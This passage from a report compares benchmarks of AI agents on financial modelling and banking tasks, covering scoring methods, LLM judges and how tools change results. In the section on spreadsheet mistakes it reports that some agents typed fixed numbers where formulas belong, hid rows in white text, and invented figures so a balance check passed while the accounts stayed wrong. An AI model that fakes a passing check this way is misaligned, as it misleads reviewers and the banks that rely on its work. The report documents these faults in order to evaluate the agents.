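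The markers also judged that one of the experts' financial models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. This count is probably more useful to a bank than the averages. GPT-5.4 took about an hour per task. If a reviewer needs 2.5 hours to check each draft, roughly what marking took, and 18.3 hours to rebuild one that isn't worth repairing, ten GPT-5.4 drafts would take 25 hours of checking and 37 of rebuilding, compared with 183 hours for doing all ten by hand. The bank would save time unless the other eight drafts each needed more than 15 hours of repairs. With Opus 4.6, checking and rebuilding alone would take 135 hours. These estimates are right only if the reviewer notices every draft that needs rebuilding, which is not safe to assume.

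The human baseline has some weaknesses. The experts were unpaid volunteers and couldn't use their usual plug-ins, which may have slowed them down and lowered their scores. Like the agents, they had the rubric while they worked, so the scores measure how well people and agents build to a known marking scheme. A finance expert marked the humans' models, while data annotators who had mostly built templates marked the agents' models under an analyst's supervision. The annotators' scores correlated with the lead expert's at 0.965, but one side could still have marked more generously. It would have been fairer to mix all 30 models together and have the same markers score them without names.

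The averages also seem to ignore the gating condition. The results table has a colour for models that failed it, yet the lowest score in the table is 35.3%. If any model failed, its score should have been zero and the average should be lower.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published expert marks for newer models on these tasks.

People couldn't mark all 25 tasks for every agent, so Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They ran it once with the detailed rubrics and once with a short 0-to-100 scoring guide written by someone without financial expertise. In this Kensho experiment, the rubrics raised the judge's correlation with experts from 0.20 to 0.63.

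The judge's scores were still too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% over the 25 tasks, while people had given them 70.9% and 61.8% on the ten tasks they marked. The two sets of tasks differ, but Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues report that the judge consistently overrated the agents. Comparing the judge's 87.5% for GPT-5.4 with the 77.2% that people gave the experts would suggest that the agent had done better, so a human baseline is useful only if the same marker scores both the agents and the experts.

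### Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking

The Kensho scores are based on partial credit, so each product earns a share of the available points. A stricter method counts only the products that meet every requirement. The two methods can produce very different results for the same work, and the difference grows as the rubric gets longer.

DeepFinance has an average of 84 criteria per task. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others. It would average 97% partial credit, but only about 8% of its products would meet all 84 criteria (0.97⁸⁴). To get half its products perfect, it would have to meet each criterion 99.2% of the time. With only three criteria per task, a 97% rate on each would make 91% of its products perfect.

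Real mistakes are not independent, because one wrong figure spoils the later ones, as in the Udemy task. Hahn and colleagues warn against counting each failed criterion as a separate error of reasoning. For the same average score, more products are perfect when mistakes cluster. An average of 97% could mean that 97 products in 100 are perfect and three are worthless, or that every product has two or three small faults. A bank would handle these two agents very differently, so it needs both the average score and the share of perfect products.

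In the newest test, Handshake AI, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate models, has agents do the work of a junior investment banker using email, chat, calendars and shared files. 商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), a Chinese-language news report that draws on eFinancialCareers, gives the November results. The tasks take a banker 15 to 30 hours and include more than 1,300 simulated emails. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, passed about 11% of the tasks. With partial credit, the top three agents averaged about 70%.

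If a pass means meeting every criterion, these two figures can both be right only if the mistakes are heavily concentrated in some of the tasks. An agent with an independent 70% chance of meeting each of just 20 criteria would meet them all less than once in 1,000 attempts. Opus 5 probably did some tasks almost entirely right and others badly.

An earlier and separate Handshake AI test, which Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, published in April, makes the choice of measure even plainer. It has 100 tasks that took bankers five hours on average, and each rubric has about 150 criteria worth between 1 and 10 points. The results for GPT-5.4, the best model then, depend on the question:

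| Question | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| What share of the points did it earn? | A little over half |
| On how many tasks did it score as highly as work that bankers would send on after light edits? | 16% |
| On how many tasks did it meet every critical criterion? | 2% |
| How many of the products that bankers rated, from any model, could they send to a boss unchanged? | None |

To get the 16% figure, Lau and colleagues asked bankers to rate products from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send), then looked for the rubric score that best separated the 4s and 5s from the rest. This is a good way to set a pass mark, because the people who would use the work decide what is good enough. More than half of the bankers said they would use the output as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

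Partial credit fits work that a person will revise anyway, such as a first draft of a credit memo, since each correct part saves some time. All-or-nothing marking fits work that nobody will check before someone relies on it, such as a payment schedule that goes straight into a bank's systems. All-or-nothing marking can be unreasonable for long documents, though, because a minor failure counts the same as a serious one. In BankerToolBench, one presentation failed a criterion because its main accent colour was Netflix red and the bank's house style was blue, while another piece of work added $75 million of cost savings to revenue.

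People would also do badly under an all-or-nothing standard. The best model that any of Kensho's experts built scored 88.6%, so all ten would have failed. Handshake AI's 11% is therefore hard to interpret without human bankers' pass rate on the same tasks, which 商傳媒 does not report.

*Finance Agent v2* (2026), from the AI-testing company Vals AI, combines the two methods. An answer that fails any "dealbreaker" criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all gets partial credit on the rest. For the Marlow memo, coverage with the new loan would be a dealbreaker, while mentioning the security on the machines would earn a point or two. On 29 October, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40% by this method. Vals AI gives the best score when only perfect answers count as 55.79% in one passage and 50.88% in another.

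The gap between the share of tasks completed and the average score is even smaller when tasks are short. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* reports results on such tasks. In the version Lau and colleagues examined, they took a person about 1.4 hours and usually had fewer than three criteria. An agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash completes 71.3% of the tasks and has an average score of 77.1%.

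### Mistakes that short questions can't show

Many short questions supply the figures, so they don't test whether a model can choose the right ones. In DeepFinance, agents often did the right calculations on the wrong inputs, an error that a marker who checked only the method would miss. In a lending task, they used the correct method to calculate how much a company could borrow, but applied it to the wrong measure of the company's earnings. In another task, they applied every rule of a drug royalty contract correctly, but to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel.

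Agents also failed to use decisive evidence they had found. Hahn and colleagues describe an acquisition, evidently Corliss, in which a later completion date cuts the price by $1.25 million. Every attempt by a leading model missed this saving, although several had noted that the buyer could choose the date. Those that noted it would have earned full marks on a short question about the contract, such as "Who may choose the completion date?" Agents also rarely challenged an assumption in the request, and they made little effort to find out who was right when two people in the files disagreed.

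Long pieces of work can also contain contradictions. In BankerToolBench, one slide gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion and the next gave it as $201.0 billion.

In a spreadsheet, a model can type in a number where a formula belongs. Suppose a Marlow spreadsheet shows the correct coverage of 1.25, so it would pass any test that checked only the answer. A lender then wants to see what happens if EBITDA falls from $40 million to $38 million. Tax would fall to $3.5 million, and coverage should drop to (38 − 3.5 − 11) ÷ 20 = 1.175, which breaks the contract. If the model typed in 1.25, the cell will still show 1.25.

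Kensho's markers and Lau and colleagues both found this fault often. Lau and colleagues name it as the main reason Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored lower than their tidy-looking work suggested. One agent went further and built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a feature that the spreadsheet program already has. Others invented figures to make a balance sheet balance, so the check at the bottom passed even though the accounts above it were wrong.

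Human experts made different mistakes. Their spreadsheets worked, but some of their forecasts were lazy, for example keeping a cost at the same percentage of sales for five years despite a visible trend. A reviewer can change such an assumption in a minute if the formulas are sound. Finding an invented number takes much longer, which may explain why markers wanted to rebuild so many of Opus 4.6's models.

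Handshake AI's newer test adds a correction to the data that arrives late in the job, a problem familiar to junior bankers. Most of the agents' errors on this test were small ones that people also make, such as quoting the wrong figure or sending an email without its attachment.

### Rankings that don't agree

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) presents the first version of Vals AI's test, which has 537 questions about company filings. An expert needed 16.8 minutes per question, at a cost of $25.66. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 46.8%. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the current version, 2.1, with 69.47%, taking three and a half minutes and costing $4.83 per question (Vals AI, *Finance Agent*).

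Those two scores don't measure progress, because Vals AI has since replaced the questions and the marking. Even the latest version change affected scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on version 2 in October and 67.85% on version 2.1 in November.

These tasks are much shorter than DeepFinance's, and they rank the models very differently:

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|
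| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.7% | 41.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.5% | 29.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4% | 57.6% |

GPT-6 Astra has the best score on DeepFinance but ranks 31st on Finance Agent. Inkling 2 Small, which costs 18 cents per question, is nearly level with the leaders on Finance Agent but far behind them on DeepFinance. Across the 13 models listed under the same name in both, the rankings correlate at only about 0.27. All 13 are in the top 38 on Finance Agent, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but a bank that used Finance Agent, the shorter test, to choose a model for long deals could easily choose badly. Two tests that involve building things can also rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) with 76.67% in October but came sixth on DeepFinance with 45.6%.

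Length and tools are both likely reasons. Vals AI gives every model the same six tools, including a calculator and a search of official filings, while Hahn and colleagues run each model in the software its users normally have, such as Claude Code for Claude. Using the same tools gives a cleaner comparison of models, but the usual software is closer to what a bank would buy.

Samaya AI's FrontierFinance shows how much tools can matter. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with only their built-in web search, then with Vals AI's six tools. GPT-5.5 rose from 20.7% to 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 33.0% to 45.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 30.6%. Samaya's own system scored 56.0%, ahead of the best model with the six tools, Claude Fable 5, at 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues credit the harness, the software around the model, but the system may also have benefited from about 4,300 similar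 questions that Samaya kept from the same pool for its own development.

In BankerToolBench, by contrast, Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2% in three harnesses, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5% and 56.7%. All three harnesses gave the agent the same files and data services. The results are compatible if access to good data matters much more than the rest of the software.

*ICBCBench* lets a reader see the effect of tools on both kinds of marking, because it has 80 questions with fixed answers and 40 research reports that a judge marks. These are GPT-5.5's scores alone and in two open-source agent frameworks:

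| | Fixed answers, English | Reports, English | Fixed answers, Chinese | Reports, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 27.5% | 62.7 | 27.5% | 57.3 |
| In DeerFlow | 52.5% | 64.9 | 60.0% | 57.7 |
| In OpenClaw | 50.0% | 59.6 | 67.5% | 59.3 |

The frameworks roughly doubled the number of correct answers but barely changed the report scores. The judge may have rewarded structure and tone more than accuracy, or the reports may depend less on hard-to-find facts than the questions do.

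The paper uses the phrase "illusion of competence" for systems that score high on reports but low on fixed-answer questions. The clearest case is Grok-3-deepsearch, which scored 56.4 on its English reports and 10% on the fixed-answer questions. But reports can earn partial credit, while fixed answers are marked right or wrong, so a system can score higher on reports without being better at them. The paper also describes the two kinds of score both as strongly correlated and as independent. Across its 19 systems, the English scores have a correlation of about 0.39, which is too weak to call strong and too high to call independent.

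### What these tests cost

Tasks that take days are expensive to write, so there are few of them and the scores are imprecise. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.6% on DeepFinance, with a 95% range of 49.5% to 66.2%, and the top four models are statistically tied. They differ much more in price. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.17 per task and GPT-6 Astra costs $6.73, though their scores are only 3.3 points apart.

Hahn and colleagues ran every task ten times per model, but repeating tasks doesn't make up for having too few. Halving the range of uncertainty would take about four times as many tasks, or 84. One person would need more than a year of full-time work to do each of them once.

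*Bank-World* (2026) has 25 tasks in each of two settings, with eight attempts per task. It calculates uncertainty intervals by resampling whole tasks, and most of the differences between models were inconclusive. On tasks with several rounds of conversation, the model with the highest average score depended on the judge. Claude Opus led when a GPT model called Sol was the judge, and Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus was the judge.

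Marking also takes a lot of work. Kensho's people spent more than 50 hours marking ten tasks. DeepFinance tested 22 models or settings, which produced 4,620 pieces of work and required about 388,000 separate marks, far too many for people to do. BankerToolBench has the best published check on an automatic marker for this kind of work. Its marker opens the spreadsheets and slides and can run code on them. It agreed with bankers on 88.2% of criteria, while bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%. Hahn and colleagues report that reviewers traced disputed marks back to the files, but they give no agreement rate.

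A bank can avoid some of these costs by using its own closed deals. It already has the files, the final memo and often a record of the hours worked. None of this is public, so a model is unlikely to have seen it in training. The tester would have to remove anything dated after the decision and keep client data inside the bank. If the bank can prepare only 30 old loans, it should run the agent on each once or twice and spend the remaining money on having the same lenders mark the old human memos and the agent's new ones, without knowing which is which.
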